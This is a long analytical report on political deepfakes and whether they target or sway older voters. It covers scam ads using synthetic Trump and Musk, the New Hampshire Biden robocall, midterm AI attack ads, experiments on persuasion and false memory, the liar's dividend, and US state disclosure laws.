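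The fake Trump offered money to every American, but the advertiser showed the ad only to older ones. Sellers of Medicare products target people over 65 because most Americans qualify at that age, but this offer had nothing to do with age. The advertiser used the same age setting for an altered video of Elon Musk promising "direct stimulus checks" on Joe Rogan's podcast. Presumably the advertiser expected older people to respond more often, though the setting is not evidence that they did.

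The Tech Transparency Project reports an estimated audience of more than a million for each of these two ads. Far fewer people probably saw them, because in Meta's archive that figure is the number of users who fit the advertiser's settings. Reaching a million people for $3,000 would cost 0.3 cents per person, which would be very cheap for advertising.

The researchers looked for scammers among the biggest spenders in Meta's category for ads about social issues, elections or politics, over four periods ending on 1 July 2025. They counted an advertiser as a scammer if it met at least two of five criteria, such as offering a benefit that fact-checkers had identified as fake or having had ads removed for deceptive practices. This method finds large operations but misses small ones. It also depends on the ads being in the political category, which Meta archives for seven years with details of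 spending and audience. Other ads disappear from the archive when they stop running, so a scammer who stayed out of the political category would have left much less evidence.

The $49 million includes spending on ads that were not deepfakes, and the investigation does not separate the two. An advertiser called Senior Health Daily USA spent more than $1.3 million, and its ad used an image of Trump with a voiceover claiming that his "first divine act" for people on Medicare was to give them a spending card. End The Wokeness, the biggest political spender on Meta in the 30 days to 1 July, offered a free hat and signed buyers up for a membership that renewed monthly. The investigation gives age settings for only a few ads.

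Even without an age setting as evidence, an ad's message can suggest that it was aimed at older people. Seven accounts with names like Golden Help For All and Medicare Health Benefits USA, all from the same network as Senior Health Daily USA, spent a total of $2.2 million in three months. They were very unlikely to be targeting 30-year-olds. Another advertiser, Freedom Asset Advocates, sold investment advice using a photograph of Musk and a warning of a "nightmare scenario for senior citizens" at "America's #1 retirement agency". These ads show that swindlers saw older people as customers, but they did not need an AI likeness to target them.

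All of these were frauds, and the scammers wanted money or personal details rather than votes. They used whichever politician suited the audience. Synthetic versions of Bernie Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Elizabeth Warren endorsed the same kind of fake relief payment. A pensioner who falsely believes that Trump has promised everyone $5,000 could vote differently because of it, but this would be a side effect of the scam.

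Some older people lost money to advertisers on the list. In a complaint to the Better Business Bureau, a 76-year-old sought a refund of $443.84 that a seller called I Love My Freedom had charged over 14 months. But that seller attracted customers with offers such as a free "Gulf of America" tumbler, and the investigation includes no confirmed victim of the deepfakes.

### The New Hampshire robocall

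The Biden robocall is the best-known attempt to use a deepfake to keep people from voting, but there is much less evidence that it was aimed at older people.

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters began getting calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The message opened with one of his pet phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told them to save their vote for November because voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump again. Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. The caller ID showed the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

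Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organized the calls. He had been working for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden for the nomination, but Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about the calls. Kramer paid a New Orleans magician, Paul Carpenter, $150 to make the recording, and later said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. The state attorney general's office estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out, so the 5,000 in AARP's guide is the low end of the range.

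The Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within days (Tuquero, 2024, *'Not the AI election'*), although callers may still use them with the recipient's consent. In September 2024 the commission fined Kramer $6 million under a law against falsifying caller ID, so he would have faced the same penalty if he had hired a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

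New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. A jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025. The verdict therefore leaves open how a court would treat the same call before an ordinary election.

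No published account appears to give the recipients' ages. Phoning is a plausible way to reach older people, since more of them have landlines, but it is also the standard way to reach voters of any age shortly before an election. Someone with the list of numbers could work out the recipients' ages by matching it to the voter file. Until that is done, the call is evidence that a deepfake can be aimed at Democrats, but it doesn't show that older voters were the target. Biden won the primary comfortably on write-in votes, but the call's effect on turnout is unknown.

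### The ad against Thomas Massie

The claim that a campaign deepfake was meant for older voters rests mostly on an ad attacking Thomas Massie. MAGA KY, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate), paid for the ad before the Republican primary of 19 May 2026 in Kentucky's fourth district. Its AI-made images show Massie holding hands with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, under the line "Thomas Massie caught in a throuple!" The narrator calls his conduct "worse than adultery".

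Massie said the ad's makers were counting on older people not to recognise the images as AI. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and The Washington Times reported nothing about how MAGA KY chose its audience. The Florida psychologists interviewed for the article predicted that older viewers would be vulnerable to the ad, but that isn't evidence of what the group intended.

Massie's view has some circumstantial support, since a television ad before a primary will reach many older voters. But that is true of every such ad, including Massie's own.

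Massie lost to Ed Gallrein, whom Trump had endorsed. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), the two sides and their allies spent $33 million on advertising in the district, almost $10 million of it in the final week. MAGA KY spent $2.25 million between 11 and 24 May, and the United Democracy Project, another outside group, spent slightly more. Because the endorsement and the other advertising could also have affected the result, it can't show whether one ad mattered, or to whom.

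### The Talarico videos

James Talarico was the target of perhaps more well-documented deepfakes than any other candidate in 2026, and they differ widely in how they might mislead.

The first video came from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee in March. In it, a synthetic Talarico reads out posts that the real Talarico wrote on social media years ago, though he never filmed the video. The fake also comments on the posts, saying "So true. So true" at one point, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). A viewer could easily think that Talarico had recently repeated these views with relish.

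In June, Citizens for Sanity published six videos over several days, including the *Sound of Music* parody. Another shows Talarico as a dishevelled street preacher wearing a sign that reads "God is nonbinary". Tuquero (2026) checked the videos against the record in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*. The song has Talarico looking forward to "changing the gender of all your offspring", although he has said that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. A third video shows him rolling out a welcome mat at the border. Talarico did once say that the border should have a giant welcome mat, but the ad leaves out that he also said it should have "a lock on the door".

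A parody can deceive people about a candidate's positions even when nobody mistakes it for a real event. The claim about children would also have been false in a leaflet. For much less than the cost of a film crew and an impersonator, AI added a lifelike Talarico singing it.

In the autumn Paxton's own campaign released an ad in which Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis. "In the beginning God was non-binary, and he wasn't a Christian," he says, and by the end he is drawing in a Bible with crayons. The ad drew on Talarico's real remarks, but Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) found that it had changed some of his wording and taken some remarks out of context. This is harder for a viewer to untangle than outright invention, because anyone who looked it up would find that Talarico had said something similar. Dale Leal notes that an AI notice appears after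 20 seconds, so anyone who has already looked away misses it.

None of these accounts mentions an age setting or other evidence that the sponsors targeted older voters. A parody of *The Sound of Music* might amuse people who saw the 1965 film in the cinema, but this is a guess, and the film also has many younger fans. The subjects (gender, religion and the border) are not specific to older voters in the way Medicare is.

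Researchers may be able to establish more clearly whether the Facebook versions of the six Citizens for Sanity videos were aimed at older voters. They could check the videos' settings in the Meta archive that supplied the age settings for the scam ads. Tuquero used the same archive to report that the videos had gained roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so the number of people is smaller.

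The videos put Talarico's campaign in an awkward position. Citizens for Sanity said it was spending a six-figure sum to promote the song. The Bulwark pointed out that condemning the ad would draw more attention to it, while staying silent might let it spread unanswered. This dilemma can harm a candidate even if no voter believes the video.

### Other ads from both parties

Republicans made most of the known AI ads of 2026, and used them against both Democrats and one another. Before the Texas Senate primary, Paxton shared an AI video of his Republican rival John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat. Cornyn posted one depicting a third Republican, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog". The Texas Tribune (2026), which reviewed five months of candidates' ads, found Paxton's video cartoonish and Cornyn's much more sophisticated. Of the two, only Paxton's disclosed its use of AI, which it did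 at the end.

Democrats provided examples too. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a largely AI-made video that put Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey in a boxing ring with Trump. Nobody would mistake it for a real fight. An ad that Crockett released in February ends with her surrounded by a crowd of supporters. Google's Gemini identified the final image as the work of Google's own AI, and some of the faces are blurred. Crockett's campaign defended the ad as the product of "hundreds of hours of real craft" without saying whether it had used AI. If the crowd was synthetic, the ad misrepresented how much support she had in a way viewers could easily believe.

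The general election brought more attempts to invent plausible scenes. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) lists ads from six states. In Michigan, a super PAC called Front Line Action showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed in a fabricated family photograph with four women in face veils. In another scene, he plays a board game with a card that reads "Death to America". Although the card is absurd, the photograph is plausible, and a voter who missed the written and spoken AI notices would have had little reason to doubt it. The group reported spending over $92,000 on ads against El-Sayed, according to the AFP story *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (eNCA, 2026).

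In Georgia, the Senate Leadership Fund ran AI-generated ads that showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments, mocking his campaign's reported spending on hair and make-up. The ads didn't disclose the use of AI, and Ossoff demanded that the group take them down. In Pennsylvania, an ad from Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor, did disclose it. In that ad, a synthetic Josh Shapiro said, "This ad was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers."

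Some deepfakes falsify only how a person looks. An ad in Kentucky's sixth district includes a deepfake of the Democrat Zach Dembo staring into the camera. Dembo told Solender that he had expected lies about his record but not about his appearance. An ad like this can make a candidate look sinister without making any claim that a fact-checker could test.

I have found no age setting for any of these either.

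### How many AI ads there were

The Wesleyan Media Project's count, the source of the earlier spending figures, is the best guide to how common such ads were. The group began the count in May 2026, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) sets out the criteria. An ad is included if it carries a notice that it uses AI, if journalists or the tracking firm AdImpact have reported that it does, or if Wesleyan's staff suspect AI and the team confirms it. The ad can be generated by AI or merely enhanced with it.

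| Date of the count in 2026 | AI ads found | Estimated spending | From Republican or conservative sponsors | From Democratic or liberal sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 18% of ads |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% |
| 15 October (ads up to 11 October) | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% |

This definition is much broader than "deepfake". Rogelberg gives the example of an AI-made handshake used in place of stock footage. An ad with two seconds of that footage and the El-Sayed ad each count as one AI ad. The spending figures, including the $137 million, are AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors paid to show the entire ads on broadcast television, streaming television and digital platforms, not what they spent on AI content or deception.

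The count is also too low, because the group can't list ads it can't detect. Co-director Michael Franz said in May that it catches "the obvious deepfakes" but misses subtler uses. Some of the growth must come from a more thorough search, since in May the staff had only just begun to check ads for signs of AI themselves. But AI ads have also become more common. Twenty of the first 33 ads had appeared since the beginning of April, and by mid-October AI ads had run in 34 states (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*).

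The method could exaggerate the party gap, but it probably doesn't explain it. Deepfakes of opponents attract news coverage, which puts them on the list, while a Democrat's synthetic stock footage might go unnoticed. However, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Democrats had, with few exceptions, kept AI out of their ads. In a survey of political consultants that Greenwood cites, more Republicans than Democrats said they used AI every day. After the election, Deck put the Republican share of AI ads at 90%, though it isn't clear that this figure came from the same count.

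The party gap could matter for older voters because Lyons found the strongest link between age and dubious content among Republicans. This is a reason to study how older Republicans responded to the ads, but it isn't evidence that the sponsors targeted them.

AI ads were also a small part of what voters saw. Dale Leal reports that by late October AdImpact estimated total spending on campaign advertising at more than $10 billion, so the $137 million was about 1.4% of the total. Even if the true figure for AI ads were three times as high, more than 95% of the money would have gone to ads without AI.

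The cheapest ads may be the most likely to go uncounted. David Martin, co-founder of the advertising technology firm Adwave, told The Washington Times that a television spot that once cost $10,000 to $15,000 to produce can now cost as little as $50. That makes television affordable for candidates for sheriff or mayor, whose ads get much less scrutiny than those in a Senate race.

### Slovakia and Ireland

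The evidence from abroad has the same gap. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Both immediately said it was fake. It appeared during the legal silence before polling day, when the media and politicians are supposed to stop campaigning, which made it harder to rebut. Šimečka's party came second in the election.

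Nobody has shown that the recording swung the election, though people often cite it as the first deepfake to do so. There is also no sign that whoever made it was targeting older Slovaks. It was audio, like the Biden robocall, but it spread on social media rather than by telephone.

The Irish case has a slightly stronger connection with age. In October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin on Facebook announced that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn from the race. It imitated the national broadcaster, RTÉ, with synthetic versions of its journalists. People who have relied on RTÉ's news for decades might be particularly inclined to trust the bulletin, but regular viewers could also easily find out that it was false by turning on the television.

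The account that posted the video was named "RTÉ News AI", which could have alerted viewers who read the name that the video was AI-generated. The video had almost 30,000 views before Meta removed it. Connolly won with about 63% of the vote, so the video could not have changed the result, though it may have affected individual voters who thought she was no longer standing.

### AI-run news pages on Facebook

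Some of the largest operations that use AI to invent political stories are run to make money rather than to influence elections. In *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) traced a network of 340 Facebook pages, run largely from Vietnam, that published fabricated stories about politics, celebrities and sport in Canada, the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Europe. The pages led readers to websites that earned money from advertising, some of it paid for by public bodies and companies that didn't know where their ads were appearing.

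The network published 355,296 posts from the start of 2025, including 3,919 on one day in May 2026. The posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or about 267 each. The researchers checked 5,894 posts from the pages devoted to Canadian news and found that 54% were false or unsupported. A typical post attached an invented quotation or statistic to a real topic.

The pages reused the same story for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties. The profit-seeking networks of 2020 that Appel and colleagues studied also used politics to draw people to outside websites, but they had to copy or write their material. AI can produce a new story for every politician and every country at almost no cost.

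Lavigne and colleagues describe a network that "targets users" with these stories, but the argument that it targeted older users rests on its choice of platform. An operator who wanted clicks on Facebook would reach many older people without thinking about age. The 95 million interactions don't show whether the network targeted older users, because one keen reader can account for hundreds of interactions.

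### The cases compared

The table starts with the strongest evidence of age targeting. "None known" means that no published evidence points to older people in particular.

| Case | Evidence of age targeting | Reach | AI label | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Trump offering $5,000, 2025 | Advertiser set the audience to over-65s | More than 1 million eligible users; actual viewers probably far fewer | None found | No confirmed victims |
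| Senior Health Daily USA, 2025 | Name of advertiser and message about Medicare | Unknown; more than $1.3 million spent | None known; not clearly a deepfake | Unknown |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | Medium only (telephone) | 5,000 to 25,000 calls | None | Effect on turnout unknown; $6 million fine, $1 million settlement, acquittal |
| AI-run Facebook pages, 2025–26 | Medium only (Facebook) | More than 95 million interactions | Unknown | Advertising income for the operators |
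| Fake RTÉ bulletin, Ireland, 2025 | Medium at most (imitation television news) | Almost 30,000 views | Only in the account's name | Connolly won easily |
| Massie ad, 2026 | Massie's accusation | Unknown | Small disclaimer | Massie lost; the ad's part in it is unknown |
| Citizens for Sanity's Talarico videos, 2026 | None known | About 1.4 million Facebook impressions by 22 June | Unknown | Effect on voters unknown |
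| Paxton's Talarico ad, 2026 | None known | Unknown | Notice after 20 seconds | Talarico protested; effect on voters unknown |
| El-Sayed ad, 2026 | None known | Unknown; sponsor reported over $92,000 against him | Written and spoken | Unknown |
| Ossoff ads, 2026 | None known | Unknown | None | Ossoff demanded removal; effect on voters unknown |
| Šimečka recording, Slovakia, 2023 | None known | Unknown | None | His party came second; no proof that the recording was the cause |

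## Whether political deepfakes change beliefs and votes

Experiments show that a deepfake can make people think less of a politician, at least for a few days. But the same false story in plain text often lowers their opinion about as much. Nobody has measured how many votes a deepfake changed in a real election, and few of the experiments report results by age.

### The Elizabeth Warren experiment

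In autumn 2020, Barari and colleagues ran one of the largest tests, with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news about that year's Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. Other feeds included a campaign attack ad, and some had nothing added.

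The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, compared with 44% for the audio and 42% for the text, according to WashU. The video also lowered Warren's rating by about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no exposure, according to a Nieman Lab report on an early version of the paper. It did not lower her rating significantly more than the audio, the text or even the attack ad did.

WashU also says that fake news was more likely to "trigger" people aged 65 and over, which presumably means that their opinion of Warren fell further. This is a rare sign that older people react more strongly to false stories even though they are no worse at spotting them, but WashU doesn't give the size of the difference. The finding also applies to fake news in general, so it doesn't show that AI is especially persuasive to older voters.

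These results are a baseline from a time of weaker tools, although the researchers worked with industry partners and a professional actor to make the fake convincing. In a newer experiment, *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false claims as text, AI-generated still images or real videos taken out of context. Again, the visual versions were not consistently more credible than text. The videos were more credible than text for claims about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but not for claims about the disappearance of flight MH370. The experiment did not test deepfake video.

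### Damage without belief

A deepfake can hurt a politician even when most viewers doubt it. Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues tested this in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands completed three surveys over about a week in 2021. Some watched a genuine political address, while others watched a deepfake of a politician saying something out of character. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

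Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that viewers found deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma far less believable than genuine videos, but their opinions of both politicians still fell. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politician. The opinions of those who already disliked the politician could not fall much further.

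Some participants read a point-by-point correction straight after the deepfake. It made them even less likely to believe the footage but didn't restore the politician's reputation. This makes it less likely that all the damage came from a minority who believed the video but weren't visible in the average. If the damage had come only from belief, reducing belief should have repaired at least some of it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports a similar problem with warnings.

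American participants who saw the video twice thought even less of Pelosi, though they found it no more believable. By the end of the week, the negative feelings had largely faded in both countries. A fake that appears in August may therefore do little harm in November, unless its makers keep showing it.

The videos may also affect votes less than their effect on reputation suggests. A supporter who likes Pelosi a little less will probably still prefer her to a Republican, and the videos didn't change views on the riot itself. Petrova doesn't report results by age.

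### False memories

Some people remember events they have seen only in a deepfake. For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025), a first-year undergraduate with no special training made deepfakes about two Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. The researchers then showed 443 people in Ireland one invented scandal among true stories and asked whether they remembered each event.

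*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of participants falsely remembered a scandal when it appeared only as text, compared with 14% for audio or video and 25% for a better video that a student had made with a paid service. This is one of the clearer signs that the quality of a deepfake matters, and the tools have improved a lot since then.

The effect on voting intentions was less consistent. Hedrih reports that the paid-for video reduced people's willingness to vote for Harris by 23% and the audio reduced it by 31%, while the fakes about McDonald had no effect. In their own summary, the researchers put the fall at "up to 20%", which is the safer figure. Participants rated how far they agreed that they would vote for each politician, and a lower rating need not change anyone's choice, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of voters would desert Harris.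 The fakes that created more false memories also didn't always reduce support more, since the better video created more false memories than the audio but lowered willingness to vote for Harris less.

When the researchers asked which stories were false, at least three-quarters of participants picked out the fake, but a third also called a true story fake. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers found no lasting effect on beliefs or memories, but they had already told everyone the truth, a debriefing that voters who see a deepfake at home don't get.

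The average participant was 38, and neither account gives results by age. Older people more often forget where they learned something, so they could be more likely to remember a scene from a fake as something they saw in the news, but this experiment can't show whether they are.

### The Utah Valley experiment

*Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, a June 2026 research summary by Amacher, Banner and colleagues at Utah Valley University, reports a test of more recent tools on 632 Americans. Participants said how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure about housing assistance. They then watched one of four videos, either real or AI-generated and either for or against the measure, and answered again. The researchers didn't mention deepfakes until after the second answer.

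Amacher and colleagues found no detectable difference between real and synthetic speakers in how far they moved people's answers, but their experiment doesn't show that either persuaded anyone. They conclude that the deepfakes influenced opinion "just as effectively as real media". However, they ignored the direction of each change, so someone who moved one step towards the video's argument and someone who moved one step away both counted as influenced. They also had no group that watched no video, so they couldn't separate the videos' effect from the small changes some people make whenever they answer the same question twice.

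The videos also argued about a policy instead of inventing a scandal. An AI-generated speaker can make an ordinary case for housing assistance without misleading viewers about housing.

The summary gives two very different detection figures, 16.4% and about 42%. Of the people shown an AI-generated video, 16.4% called it a deepfake, 58.7% thought it was real, and about 25% were unsure. The 42% is the share of correct answers about real and synthetic videos combined among people who said they were not at all familiar with deepfakes, compared with 41% among those who said they were extremely familiar. The 42% figure is higher than 16.4% because most people guess "real", which is the right answer for a real video.

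Despite those right answers, participants appear to have had almost no ability to tell the two kinds of video apart. Across the whole sample, 19.3% of guesses were "deepfake". If half the participants saw each kind of video, about 22% of those who watched a real one called it a deepfake, compared with 16.4% of those who watched a synthetic one. On the same assumption, only about 35% of all answers were correct.

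No age group was meaningfully better at detection, as one would expect if almost nobody could tell the difference. But only about 316 people saw a synthetic video, so each age group was small and the study could easily have missed a gap of several points. Amacher and colleagues don't report changes of opinion by age.

### From the laboratory to a campaign

These effects could be weaker in real campaigns, because most voters never see a given deepfake, while participants in an experiment watch whatever the researchers show them. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit and found that 5.9% of election-related images were deepfakes. Most of these were benign or nonpolitical, and harmful ones attracted only 0.1% of all views on X. Tech Policy Press's *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes*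 found that most political deepfakes in a Purdue University database weren't meant to mislead.

Voters who see a harmful fake also see many other messages. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) summarises the argument that one false message rarely persuades people who receive many competing ones. On this view, misinformation mostly reaches strong partisans, whose votes it can't change.

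Other features of a campaign could strengthen the effects. Advertisers repeat their ads far more than twice. Lyons found that repetition raises belief in false headlines slightly more among people over 60, and the Pelosi result suggests that repetition can damage a reputation without raising belief. Also, no researcher asks people watching television at home to judge what they have seen.

Election results can't settle whether deepfakes change votes. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports that a candidate for mayor in Louisiana partly blamed a deepfake ad for his defeat. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) notes that James Talarico won in Texas despite being among the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. Without the deepfakes, the Louisiana candidate might still have lost and Talarico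 might have won by more.

### How many votes a deepfake could move

A rough calculation shows which unknowns matter most. The number of voters who switch is

voters who switch = N × r × t × s × p

where N is the number of eligible citizens, r the share who see the deepfake, t their turnout, s the share of voters who are open to persuasion and p the share of those who change their minds. Take an imaginary state and make these assumptions:

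- The state has a million eligible citizens aged 65 and over.
- The deepfake reaches 15% of them. This is the share of adult Facebook users that all 49 deceptive networks together reached in 2020, so it is generous for one online video but could be low for a television ad.
- Turnout is 74.7%, as it was for this age group in 2024, and the deepfake doesn't affect it.
- Only 10% of voters are open to persuasion. The rest will vote as planned whatever they see.
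- Persuadable voters choose the candidate they rate higher. The gap between their two ratings follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 20 points.
- The deepfake lowers its target's rating by 4.53 points for every viewer, as in the Warren experiment, and leaves the rival's rating alone.

A persuadable voter switches if they had rated the target less than 4.53 points ahead. That margin is 0.23 standard deviations, and about 9% of a bell curve lies between zero and that point. The result is 1,000,000 × 0.15 × 0.747 × 0.10 × 0.09, or about 1,000 people.

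The table adds two other scenarios and compares older voters with an equally large group aged 18 to 24, whose turnout was 47.7%.

| Scenario | Share who see it | Share open to persuasion | Fall in rating by election day | Switchers aged 65 and over | Switchers aged 18 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen early, three-quarters of the effect gone | 15% | 10% | 1.13 points | 250 | 160 |
| Seen just before voting | 15% | 10% | 4.53 points | 1,000 | 640 |
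| Heavy television advertising, weak party loyalties | 60% | 30% | 4.53 points | 12,000 | 7,700 |

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 1,000 switches change the margin by 2,000 votes. Suppose older people make up a quarter of the state's eligible citizens and overall turnout is 65.3%. About 2.6 million people then vote, and the older switchers change the margin by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the television scenario, they change it by about 0.9 points, which could decide a close race.

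Turnout alone makes the older group's figure more than 50% larger than the younger group's. Firmer loyalties among older voters could cancel out this difference. If only 6.4% of them were open to persuasion, compared with 10% of younger voters, the two groups would produce the same number of switchers. A stronger reaction to false stories among older voters, as WashU reported, would increase their number of switchers.

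All these figures compare a deepfake with no attack at all. A campaign without AI would probably have run an ordinary attack ad, and in 2020 such an ad did about as much damage as a deepfake. The number of votes changed by AI itself could therefore be close to zero, unless its low cost lets campaigns make many more attacks.

### False voting instructions

Party loyalty offers little protection against a fake that gives the wrong election date or tells people to stay at home, as the New Hampshire robocall did. Suppose such a call reaches 10,000 people in each of two age groups, 65 and over and 18 to 24, and a hypothetical 2% of those who would have voted obey it. At 2024 turnout rates, the older group would lose about 149 votes and the younger group about 95. Older people may be less likely to obey, however, because they have voted many times and know the procedure.

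Dull fakes may also be the hardest to spot. In a second experiment by Barari and colleagues, 89% of participants recognised a deepfake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% recognised one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about taxes. A deepfake of an official calmly announcing a change of polling place would be much more like the Clinton clip.

Corrections should work better against false voting instructions than they do for a damaged reputation, because the harm comes from believing the instruction, and fact-checks reduce belief. But the correction has to arrive before the polls close. The fact that a deepfake's effects fade within a week doesn't help, because a false instruction has to work for only a day.

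Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, consistently pushed back against election conspiracies, but most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video. A voter who hears a suspicious recording about a polling place change may therefore get a better answer by asking a chatbot whether the polling place has moved than by asking whether the recording is real.

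No published experiment appears to have tested whether deepfaked instructions keep people of different ages from voting. Researchers can't ethically give real voters false instructions before a real election.

### The liar's dividend

Politicians can gain support by falsely calling a true story fake. Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, using real scandals in which four politicians had made offensive remarks. Some participants saw no reply from the politician. Others saw a reply in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed opponents.

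When the scandal appeared as text, stressing uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. Gains of that size would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 57th or 58th percentile. Blaming opponents also raised support among people from the other party, by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 among the politician's own side.

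AI may contribute little to this. Claiming misinformation worked better than apologizing, but not significantly better than a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to make.

False denials helped less when participants had seen the politician on video, working in only one of four tests. In that test, in November 2022, the politician blamed opponents, but the same reply hadn't worked in February 2021. The one positive result could be chance, or such denials may become more believable as people hear more about deepfakes. Both tests took place before realistic AI video was widely available, so they are weak evidence of how a denial would fare now.

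Calling real footage false can also make it less credible without helping the person in it. In a study involving Franziska Marquart of the University of Copenhagen, labeling an authentic video misinformation or disinformation reduced its credibility for three days but didn't change viewers' policy preferences. The study had two rounds, and 788 people completed both. President Trump made such an accusation in September 2025, when he said that a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI-generated after his team had indicated that it was real, according to an Associated Press report listed in *CivicBench* (2026).

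Partisans often reject real evidence without being prompted. Barari and colleagues showed people authentic footage of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president. Half of Republicans believed it was real, compared with 20% of Democrats. If older people favour their own side more strongly, as the studies of headlines suggest, they may be especially willing to dismiss real footage that embarrasses it.

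Schiff and colleagues don't report whether the liar's dividend varies with age. According to their *Supporting Material*, they used generation only as a control variable, and the median participant was between 40 and 44. Among people from the other party, blaming opponents worked better on those who were less familiar with deepfakes. Older people may be less familiar with them on average, but this evidence is indirect and comes from only one subgroup.

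In an experiment reported in the supplement, a short fact-check confirming the original story eliminated the politician's gain. However, that gain was only about 0.08 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, so the fact-check had little to undo.

Deepfakes can also create doubt without a politician's help. In an early experiment described in Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here*, people who saw a fake video of Obama insulting Trump were no more likely to believe he had said it than people who saw a version that revealed the trick, but they were more likely to be unsure. In *False failures, real distrust*, a deepfake about an infrastructure failure modestly increased distrust of government among about 300 Americans (by 0.24 standard deviations) but had no effect in Singapore.

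*Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Christoffersen, 2026) reports surveys of about 1,000 Americans during the 2024 election and about another 1,000 after it. Those who thought they had seen more synthetic campaign material had less confidence in the results. But a survey can't show which came first, and people who already distrust elections may be quicker to suspect that what they see is fake.

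## State disclosure laws and whether they work

More than 30 US states have passed laws on political deepfakes, and most of those laws require a notice instead of banning the deepfake. In 2026, nearly three-quarters of the AI ads that researchers identified carried no notice. But many of those ads were legal, and nobody appears to have published a count of the illegal ones. Federal courts have blocked or struck down several of the stricter laws.

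### How many states have laws

Thirty-one states had election deepfake laws in June 2026, according to a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a bipartisan body that tracks bills for lawmakers. The count appears in *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), an article by a policy scholar at the University of Denver. Twenty-eight of these states required disclosure, and the other three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) prohibited certain deepfakes even if they carried an AI notice.

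Other counts differ partly because some laws are no longer in force. *Tracker*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, showed enacted laws in 33 states at its last update on 15 June 2026. But the Massachusetts law expired in February 2025 and a court struck down Hawaii's, which leaves 31. In August, Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026) cited an NCSL figure of about 29 laws in effect. That figure may leave out California as well as Hawaii, since courts have blocked laws in both.

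Almost all of these laws are recent. Only five states had one before 2024, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Maine, Tennessee, Vermont, Maryland and Louisiana passed their first laws between January and June 2026. The bills had bipartisan support in every state where they passed, but Louisiana's governor vetoed two in 2024 and Virginia's governor vetoed two in 2025.

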